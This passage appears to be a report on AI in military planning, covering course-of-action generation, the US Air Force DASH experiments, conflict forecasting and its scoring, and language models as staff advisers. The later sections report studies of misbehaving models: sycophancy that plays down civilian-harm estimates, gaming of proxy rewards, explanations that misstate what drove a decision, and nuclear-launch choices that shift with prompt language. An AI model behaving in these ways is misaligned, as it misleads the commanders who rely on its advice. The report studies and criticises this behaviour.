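Suppose a brigade commander wants to keep an enemy column from crossing a river before dawn, but needs the bridge intact for the brigade's own advance the next day. In mission analysis, the staff works out what this requires, what limits apply and which facts are still missing. Intelligence officers estimate what the column is likely to do. The staff then develops several options, such as mining the approach road, holding the near bank with anti-tank missiles or shelling the column as it forms up. It tests each option against the enemy's likely responses in a wargame, then compares the options,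 and the commander chooses one. Park and colleagues stress the intelligence estimate, because a plan built on the wrong idea of the enemy's intentions can fail even if the staff carries out the later steps well.

Before the wargame, US planning doctrine screens each option with five tests:

| Test | What it asks | An option that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Would it accomplish the mission within the commander's intent? | Blowing up the bridge |
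| Feasible | Are there enough time, forces and supplies? | Using a battalion that is five hours away when dawn is in four |
| Acceptable | Is the expected gain worth the cost and risk? | Stopping the column at the cost of half the brigade |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ in substance from the other options? | The same ambush, 200 metres further along the road |
| Complete | Does it state who does what, when, where and how? | Shelling the column with nobody assigned to observe it |

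If the data are right, software can help most with feasibility, which is largely arithmetic on distances, fuel and stocks. Acceptability depends on how much risk the commander is willing to take. The test for distinguishable options becomes more important with AI, because software can easily produce dozens of near-copies. The number of options therefore means little until someone has checked how many really differ.

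Ranking the options adds another judgement, which is how much each criterion should count. A common method scores each option on several criteria and takes a weighted average. Suppose shelling the column scores 9 for speed and 4 for limiting losses, while holding the bank scores 6 and 8. If speed has 70% of the weight, shelling ranks first by 7.5 to 6.6. If it has 40%, holding the bank ranks first by 7.2 to 6.0. A commander who sees only the ranked list cannot tell how close the result was or which weights produced it.

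### How software generates plans

Park and colleagues value older, rule-based planning tools because users can see why the tools gave a result. Newer systems mostly rely on search, reinforcement learning or language models, and some combine them.

A *search* program starts from the current situation, lists the possible actions, uses a model of the battlefield to predict the result of each, and continues from the most promising results. The number of possibilities grows quickly. Ten units with five possible actions each have almost 10 million combinations for a single step, so the program has to discard most possibilities early, including some that might have turned out well.

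In *reinforcement learning*, software plays a simulated battle many times and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Once trained, it can respond almost instantly, but its behaviour is fitted to the simulator, including any ways the simulator differs from real combat.

A *language model* can draft a plan from the commander's intent, stated in ordinary words, without training on that particular battle. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested this early on in a military scenario built in the strategy game StarCraft II. On average, the language model's plans earned more reward than those of all the earlier AI systems it was compared with, including the best one based on reinforcement learning, and human feedback improved them further. But its plans also led to more casualties among friendly forces. Whether they were better depends on how much the reward counted those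 losses, the same problem of weights that arises in ranking options.

Language models can write fluent plans that are impossible to carry out, so some developers add a separate check. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents draft a plan together and a simulation tests it against an opponent. Mission success was 19.4% higher than with a language model that wrote the plan in one step, and the average cost of the operation was 41.7% lower. A plan that passes such a check has worked only in simulation, and predicting whether it would succeed in a real battle raises further problems.

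Vidra and Kanhai (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, report a more basic fault in their own benchmark for comparing planning methods. The program stored the description of each scenario but never used it, so the description had no effect on the plans. They fixed the fault, but it suggests a simple test for any planning tool, which is to change the situation and see whether the plan changes.

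The most detailed recent evidence on language models concerns mission analysis, the step before anyone proposes an option. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. The models had to write a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. Another AI model graded the results against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by planning experts.

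The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across all models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated outright in a single document and 33% for judgements the model had to infer. At least six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, the model wrote only "willing regional partners" when the documents named seven partner governments. The models did worst at identifying what the commander would still need to know before deciding, with a pass rate of 31%. Each analysis also contained about four of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

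Omissions are hard to catch in review because nothing in the text looks wrong. A planner can see that a proposed route crosses a minefield, but has to know the situation well to notice that the analysis leaves out a neighbouring unit.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work for the vendor Scale AI, did not have human planners write analyses for comparison. A real staff might also miss many of the 1,257 points, especially within the word limit, so we cannot tell from the 62% whether the models are better or worse than people. The gap between stated and inferred points is more informative because it appeared in every model.

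### The DASH experiments of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with people in three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a team of military programmers built small tools for one narrow planning task at a time, with operators available to advise them. Nearly all the published results come from Air Force officials and press releases.

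DASH-1, in April, focused on deciding which actions, from attack to rescue, are possible, permitted and desirable for a given object. Air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during operations, worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as people. Since the unaided round came first, practice might explain part of the gain in speed.

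DASH-2, in July, covered choosing a weapon for each target, which is close to the weaponeering that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave to experienced people. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part, said the software generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. Some of the software's options were not viable. As an example, Claude described a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud, which can block infrared. He thought two weeks was too short to build in the necessary checks.

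According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the machines generated 30 times as many options as human teams, whereas Claude's figures give a ratio of about three. The two accounts probably describe different tools or different ways of counting. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools were again about as accurate as people. One change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, so that an operator with 300 options would have had fewer than 30 invalid ones to weed out instead of 90.

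The task in DASH-3, held in September, was to propose "battle courses of action", which are narrower than a brigade's plan. For a bomber attack, for example, the tool had to propose approach routes, refuelling, intelligence support and ways of suppressing air defences. Other problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part.

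*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

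### How far the 97% figure reaches

The speed advantage is too large to explain away, though the published times may leave out work people did beforehand. The quality comparison needs more care, and Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several important qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97% is the score of the best of the six companies' tools, while the 48% is for human operators in general. Choosing the highest score after a test overstates the winner's quality, because the winner is often lucky as well as good. If all six tools produced valid plans 90% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 96% by chance alone. The Air Force did not say how many plans it judged or how the other tools scored, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of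 this effect or the margin of error. Luck could hardly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the average tool may have done much worse than the best one.

The human participants probably scored lower than they would have in their normal work. Most had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand, including tables of weapon performance, but people forgot or misremembered some of it. Ohlund defended the design by arguing that future operations will mix these fields. That is a fair reason to test people this way, and an advantage in handling unfamiliar facts would be valuable in war, but the results don't show how the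 software compares with an experienced staff doing its usual work.

The test used unclassified stand-ins for the real figures because approval to use new software on classified networks can take months. This made the test less familiar to the operators, who were used to real systems. So nobody has yet shown that the tools work equally well with the larger, messier data on classified networks.

The winning tool's developers had also prepared its inputs by standardising all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore depended on both that preparation and the algorithm, and the time of under a minute covers only generating the plans. In an operation, someone would have to repeat the preparation whenever the data changed, unless another program did it reliably. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's argument about data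 applies here as well.

DASH-3 did not settle the problem with clouds either. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. A tool could therefore reach 97% without having learned to check whether clouds block an infrared weapon's line of sight to its target.

Finally, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force team lists for producing an executable plan. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and the errors were independent, all thirteen would succeed in

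0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67,

or about 67% of cases. To reach 97% for the whole chain, each step would need a success rate of about 99.8%. Independence is an assumption, and the result depends on it. If the errors always fell on the same difficult plans, 97% would still come through intact. If no two errors ever fell on the same plan, only 61% would. People who check the work between steps can raise any of these figures, but the checking takes time. Human planners face the same arithmetic, and their success rates for the other twelve steps are also unknown.

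Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use. He called course-of-action generation "one small portion of the larger apparatus" in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, which describes a broader Air Force model of more than 50 command decisions.

### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH linked three tools from different developers, one for each task of the 2025 series. The first recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the available means of doing it, and the last added the supporting forces. Air Force researchers built a program that passed data between the tools.

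This was a chance to measure how errors build up. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, about 91% of plans would be right. But the published results concern speed. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. She also reports that plan quality rose markedly in the second week, after developers had acted on the operators' feedback, but does not give the share of plans that were viable. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

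The Air Force announced the end of another DASH round on 8 September (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Software recorded how the crew performed with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force has data to compare the two. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

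Ohlund said this round had moved on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are closer to what commanders face, but the plans will be harder to score. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four trained planners to mark the same 190 items in the models' mission analyses simply as pass or fail, the planners split two against two on 26.

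## Prediction: forecasting breakdowns, enemy moves and outcomes

Plans depend on forecasts. The supply officer with six trucks assumed that each battery would fire 500 shells the next day, and the brigade commander at the river had to estimate what the enemy column would do. Software can help with both, but it is much more likely to be right about shell use than about the enemy's moves.

### From missiles to campaigns

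The predictions in this table run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Prediction | What determines the answer | Past cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Where a ballistic missile will land | Speed, angle, gravity and air resistance | Test flights, plus laws that hold for every flight |
| When an engine will fail | Wear, heat, dust and how crews treat it | Many similar engines, but few failures of any one kind |
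| How much ammunition a unit will need | Its own plans, the terrain and the enemy's actions | Regular reports from many units |
| What the enemy will do next | A hidden decision that can still change | Few, some of them staged to deceive |
| Whether unrest will break out | The choices of many people who react to each other | Hundreds at most |
| How a campaign will end | All of the above, plus politics | Very few that are comparable |

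The first question is largely one of physics. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket fired at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1,000 metres a second, that is about 102 kilometres. If the radar reads the speed 1% too high, the predicted impact point is about two kilometres too far away. An operator can calculate the likely error in this way. But physical laws don't guarantee reliable long-range forecasts. Probasco and colleagues point out that weather follows well-understood laws and that instruments measure it constantly, yet forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead.

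Software that predicts engine failures learns from the vibration, temperature and repair records of similar engines, because nobody can model the physics of every bearing and grain of sand. A mechanic can check a warning by opening the engine, but if the mechanic then replaces the part, nobody finds out when it would have failed.

Demand for supplies depends more on people. It is easier to forecast for a whole corps than for one battery because the errors for individual units partly cancel out, unless an enemy offensive raises demand everywhere on the same day. Similarly, civilian models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

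The enemy's next move is harder still to predict, because the enemy hides it and can change it. Suppose software predicts that an enemy column will take the northern road, and the brigade mines that road. If enemy scouts notice, the column takes a southern road instead. The prediction may have been right when the software made it, but the record will show an error. Similarly, a warning that deters an attack looks like a false alarm and enters the next model's training data as one. The enemy can also mislead the model, for example by driving empty trucks up the northern road with their lights on.

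Unrest is hard to predict because it depends on the opinions of many people, which can only be inferred from what they say and do. Social media users differ from the wider population, and software that classifies the sentiment of posts in one Arabic dialect may make mistakes in another. Developers sometimes add simulated data when real cases are scarce. This works for missiles and tanks because engineers understand the mechanics and can test the simulation, but nobody has a comparable model of how a crowd decides to march.

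Some vendors promise long-range forecasts. Probasco and colleagues quote the US contractor Leidos, which advertised "accurate, global forecasts" for turbulent environments up to five years ahead, though a buyer would have to wait five years to check the longest of them.

The order in the table can change with the lead time. For example, it is easier to predict where a column on a road without exits will be in ten minutes than how many engines an army will need in three years.

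### Uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Probasco and colleagues use a fair coin to explain irreducible uncertainty. After enough flips, an observer can be almost certain that the chance of heads is 50%, but still can't predict the next flip. They object to a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation, and compare predicting where the enemy will move to guessing an opponent's next choice in rock, paper, scissors. The game is harder to predict than the coin in one respect, because a player can react to the forecast. A player who notices that an opponent expects rock will switch to scissors or paper.

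Questions about an enemy often combine two kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may not know what the enemy commander has decided, and the commander may not have decided yet. An intercepted order would settle the question, but only if the commander has already signed one. Analysts usually can't tell whether that has happened, so they can't know how much better a forecast could get.

Probasco and colleagues' alternative wording, that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, is therefore more honest than a flat "90% chance of an uprising", but it still leaves out a lot:

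- It doesn't give the number of cases. Nine out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but nine out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.
- The usual rate is missing. If unrest occurred in 85% of all periods of that length, the indicators add little.
- It says nothing about unrest that began without the indicators, so a quiet screen may be no comfort.
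- Users can't see how many combinations of indicators the developers tried.

The last omission can make chance results look impressive. Suppose developers test 1,000 combinations with no predictive value. Each occurred in ten past cases, and unrest followed half the time regardless of the combination. By chance, about 11 of the combinations would have preceded unrest in at least nine of their ten cases.

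### How to score a forecast

Forecasts can be scored only if they are expressed as numbers. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, describe a 1951 US estimate that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had issued it what they meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

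The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *f*ᵢ is the stated probability, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. The Soviet Union did not invade, so a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04 and one of 80% would have scored 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and nobody can expect to do better than that on fair coin flips. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on one public benchmark in October 2025.

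Forecasts can be checked for calibration in the same way as detections. About 20% of the forecasts made at 20% should come true. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* gave each forecast on a popular question less weight, because some questions drew up to 20 times as many forecasts as others. A military check needs a similar correction, because 300 daily forecasts about one war amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

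Plain accuracy is as misleading for rare attacks as for rare military vehicles. If attacks occur in ten of 1,000 district-weeks, software that always predicts no attack is 99% accurate but useless. A commander would much rather have a program that issues 20 warnings and correctly predicts six of the attacks, even though its four missed attacks and 14 false alarms reduce its accuracy to 98.2%.

The Brier score ranks the two correctly, though the difference looks tiny. Always answering 0% scores 0.0100, and always answering 1% scores 0.0099. If the second program gives a probability of 30% with each warning and 0.4% otherwise, which matches what happened, it scores about 0.0082. That is 17% better than always answering 1%. *How to measure metacognition* splits the score into parts that explain the difference:

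Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − resolution

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Always answering 1% produces no calibration error here, but it also has no resolution. The second program's advantage comes entirely from resolution.

### Few combat models have passed a real test

A commander choosing between plans wants to know which is likely to win. Citing a 2022 literature review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, Probasco and colleagues report, without giving a number, that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models that are not based on physics.

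Many models of battle build on equations by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. In his square law, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. With *x* and *y* soldiers on the two sides, and *b* and *a* for how deadly each soldier on side *x* and side *y* is,

d*x*/d*t* = −*ay* and d*y*/d*t* = −*bx*,

which means that *bx*² − *ay*² stays constant throughout the battle. If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally deadly ones to the end, the larger side wins with about 1,732 left. If each soldier on the smaller side is three times as deadly, the larger side still wins, but with 1,000 left. At five times as deadly, the smaller side wins with about 447 left. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that staff can only estimate before the fighting starts, and that changes with morale, surprise and terrain.

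Minguela-Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Support for Battle Operational–Strategic Decision-Making*, criticise other work for validating models with unrealistic assumptions or made-up examples. They tested their own model, which adjusts a general form of Lanchester's equations as a battle unfolds, on the German invasion of Crete in 1941. The model matched the data almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the historical sources lacked some of the casualty figures from during the battle, and the researchers filled them in by assuming that Lanchester's square law held. They then fitted closely related equations with four adjustable numbers to as few as seven data points at a time. A good fit was likely even if the real battle had gone quite differently from day to day.

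Even the total losses are uncertain. The Germans estimated their casualties at 6,000, while the British put German losses at 6,000 killed and 9,000 wounded. In a doctoral thesis of the same year, Minguela Castro adds Iwo Jima and Kursk and argues that the results apply to land combat today because it has not essentially changed since the Second World War. This claim is hard to accept now that cheap drones watch and attack so much of what moves on the battlefield.

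### Warnings of attacks and wars

Forecasting whether an attack will happen is a narrower task than forecasting who will win. In 2019, US intelligence officers in Afghanistan began developing Raven Sentry to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, described the project in the journal *Parameters* in 2024. The software looked for patterns in unclassified data such as past attacks, weather, news reports and commercial satellite images. By October 2020 it was about as accurate as human analysts, at roughly 70%, and much faster. The project ended with the US withdrawal in August 2021.

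The 70% figure is hard to interpret. If attacks followed 70% of the warnings, the software did very well for such a rare event, though the figure would not show how many attacks it missed. If 70% of all its answers were correct, always predicting "no attack" might have been more accurate. Raven Sentry also ran for less than a year after reaching that level, too short to learn how the Taliban would have adapted to it.

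Today's public conflict-forecasting systems provide much better evidence because their developers publish forecasts before the events. One of the best known is the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which governments and UN bodies consult mainly to prevent conflicts or limit the harm. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving at least one state. The teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, by country or for squares about 55 kilometres across. They also produced forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data from before that year.

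Zeros make up 87% of the monthly death counts for countries and 99% of those for squares. The organisers therefore tested very simple rules on data from 2018 to 2023. Their main score extends the Brier score to quantities and is measured in deaths, and lower is better.

| Simple rule | Average error, countries | Average error, squares |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecast zero deaths | 56.8 | 0.45 |
| Repeat the last known month, with slight variation | 158.2 | 2.15 |
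| Use the range of the same place's last 12 months | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Use the range of all places over 20 years | 56.2 | 0.45 |

Forecasting from the last 12 months beats always forecasting zero by only 13% for countries, and does worse for squares. Repeating the last known month did worst in 2023, with an average error of 679 for countries. This was probably because of Ethiopia, where the last known month was October 2022, just before a peace agreement in early November ended the war in Tigray.

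Sophisticated models have often failed to beat such rules. In an earlier VIEWS contest, most models scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. In the 2023/24 contest, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a benchmark based on recent months led both rankings in February 2025, ahead of every team's model. More recent results are better. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), from a crisis early-warning centre at the German armed forces' university in Munich, reports models that consistently beat benchmarks based on conflict history up to a year ahead. Combining models also helps. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that the combined forecast in the earlier contest was significantly better than the average single model.

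Forecasting models are still weak at predicting new wars. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) presents a model that learns only from past deaths and makes forecasts for areas that had deaths in the previous 12 months. About 10% of later deaths came from outbreaks this method cannot predict. The paper also explains that a model trained to minimise its average error will rarely predict an outbreak, because the expected penalty for a false alarm outweighs the small chance of being right. It proposes an extra reward for predicting outbreaks, which would help commanders more than a small improvement in tracking wars they already know about.

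Average errors also depend heavily on a few large wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries with conflict deaths between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 of those deaths, more than three times as many as the next country. A model could improve its score a lot by forecasting deaths in Ukraine more accurately and still miss every new conflict.

Hegre and colleagues want forecasters to publish a full range of outcomes with probabilities, partly because different risks can have the same average. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first calls for an evacuation plan.

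### Software against professional forecasters

Probasco and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI is less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis when observations are scarce, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the case. This argument fits purely statistical models better than current language models, because the latter can read the news, compare historical cases and reason about a single event.

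AI forecasts have improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, a statistical tie. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

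*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports a similar result, that several systems have probably caught up with superforecasters. Some ForecastBench questions are based on conflict data, but the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to adjust for the different questions used since. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers the two close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

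These results undercut the claim that only people can forecast human affairs. But a tie with professionals measures only relative skill, and both teams may do badly on a question nobody can answer.

Military questions also differ from the public ones. Metaculus gives the number of cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter as a typical question from its spring 2026 round. Forecasters of that number don't have to allow for deliberate deception, as they would when an army may be staging a false attack. The winning bot in that round ran several news searches before each forecast, but news coverage of a brigade's plans for tonight is likely to be thin or wrong. A military system would have intercepts and drone video instead, which might be more informative but are also what the enemy would most want to manipulate.

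Public questions sometimes come with another aid, the price on a prediction market, which summarises what many people think. According to *The copier line*, a 2026 critique of ForecastBench, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Secret questions have no such price. This kind of aid doesn't explain the Metaculus result, however, because the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

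Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a broad set of questions, but it works against a system whose main purpose is to warn of a surprise attack.

An armed force could test how well the public results apply to military forecasting by running the same contest on its own secret questions. In 2018, Mandel and Tetlock urged intelligence services to track the accuracy of their products systematically. They also cited studies in which strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident, an error that statistical adjustment can reduce. The contest would need many more questions than the 99 in Metaculus's spring comparison. If only 1% of military questions ended in an attack, 99 questions would probably include one attack or none.

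## Language models as staff advisers

Language models let staff question an AI-DSS in ordinary sentences instead of learning a query tool. The models can also summarise long reports, draft orders and explain a recommendation. Wood and colleagues give the example of Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and social-media data. Palantir says users can ask it about its recommendations in plain English.

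Some models also work as agents, meaning that they call other software. Suppose an officer in the brigade at the river asks which units could shell the enemy column before dawn. The model writes a query for the database of friendly positions, a program runs it and returns the results as text, and the model sends those positions to a tool that calculates ranges. The model continues calling tools until it has enough information to answer. Mistakes in this process are easy to miss. If the first query leaves out a battery on loan from another brigade, the officer gets a ranking of units that looks sensible but omits that battery.

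Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how one conversation with a language model might cover several steps of targeting. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list, learns that it is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already in place. The system proposes a strike, reports that the available munition has a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of the harm to civilians.

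### Claude's place in Maven

Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote that Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, adds that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence and has since had to switch to other models. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on freedom to use the software for any lawful purpose.

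The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). These are impressions from a buyer and a seller, and they include no error rates for the old model or the new ones. Switching models also makes earlier tests less useful, because models differ a lot in how they answer the same question.

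### Why an open-ended assistant is hard to test

A tool with one task, such as the line-of-sight calculator for snipers, is fairly easy to test. Probasco and colleagues contrast such tools with early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, look up facts about the countries at war, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to a drone. This kind of system is harder to test because nobody can list everything a user might ask it. Users are also likely to use it for tasks that testers didn't check, partly because conversing with it encourages them to think of it as a human companion.

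Even a narrow set of test questions grows quickly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes NDM Bench, a test of nuclear-policy advice built by CSIS and Scale AI. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios. Varying only the countries involved and a few sentences of framing turned these into 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times, for 380,560 responses. The questions were all multiple choice, with two to five options. A staff adviser has to answer free-form questions about a situation that changes by the hour, often with no agreed right answer to score against.

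### Invented facts and unreliable explanations

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Nothing in that process checks the text against the world, so when the model lacks the right detail, it may supply a plausible one. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a version of this problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models apparently repeated the history they had learned instead of using the situation they were given. The same error would be dangerous in a headquarters facing an enemy that has changed its tactics.

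League and Dawson do not say how many games they ran. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues provide a better measure of a related error. They counted roughly four mistakes per mission analysis, including unconfirmed reports treated as fact. The organisers of DASH-3 saw no invented facts, though the tools in DASH-3 had narrow tasks and carefully prepared data.

A language model's explanation can be wrong about why the model gave its answer, even when every fact in the explanation is right. The model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, and they don't have to include the factor that determined the answer. One way to detect this is to change something in the input that the explanation doesn't mention and see whether the answer changes.

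Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied the language of the prompt. Nine models advised Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, on its last move in a contest with Beta, which had none. They could choose any level from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch), and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When the two sides were tied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When Alpha was already certain to win, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones.

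In one English run, the model justified launching by writing that a launch removed all uncertainty at no risk. That was equally true in the Japanese version, but there the model declined to launch on moral grounds. An officer who read only the English explanation would have no reason to suspect that the language had affected the advice.

The model's stated reasons still carry some information about its decisions. In the 30 English runs where Alpha was sure to win, the model launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17. But the model writes its reasons and decision together, so this does not show that the moral reasoning caused the restraint.

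### Answers that change with the wording

Users can get different advice by rephrasing a question or asking it again. Models usually choose each word partly at random from likely options, and each choice affects the words that follow, so a small change at the start can lead to a different conclusion.

In NDM Bench, the models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The order of the options changed on every run, but the models chose each position about equally often, so order alone probably explains little of the disagreement.

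An instruction with no military content can also change how often a model launches. In the scenario where Alpha was sure to win, Claude Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to do all its analysis in English. When Touchent kept the same English prompt but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

Changing the countries' names also has a large effect. Across the eight models in NDM Bench, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. As Jensen and colleagues point out, this is not necessarily a bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. Doctrine explains less well the results of *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a small experiment on a personal blog. The model had to decide whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of its own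 civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so results for one model may not hold even for another from the same developer.

### Agreeing with the user and chasing the wrong goal

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down estimates of civilian harm when accurate ones would complicate the mission. They write that experiments with frontier models have shown sycophancy and the other technical failures they list, but they don't report how often these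 failures occur.

NDM Bench comes close to measuring sycophancy. Some prompts included one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, much as a superior might hint at a preferred option. Together, the two sentences increased the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models. Because the sentences always appeared together, the effect of the hint can't be separated from the effect of the graver threat. The arms control questions all gave a local official's opinion, which would have allowed a more direct test if some prompts had left it out.

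A model can also do well on a measurable stand-in for the real goal while missing the goal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model rewarded for confirmed targets may favour unimportant ones that are easy to confirm. A model rewarded for following doctrine may perform badly against an enemy who fights in ways the doctrine does not cover. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decisions, cautions against scoring plans only by enemy casualties or territory gained, because this risks repeating the errors of past wars of attrition. COA-GPT's StarCraft II plans are a measured example of the problem, because they earned a higher reward but led to heavier friendly casualties.

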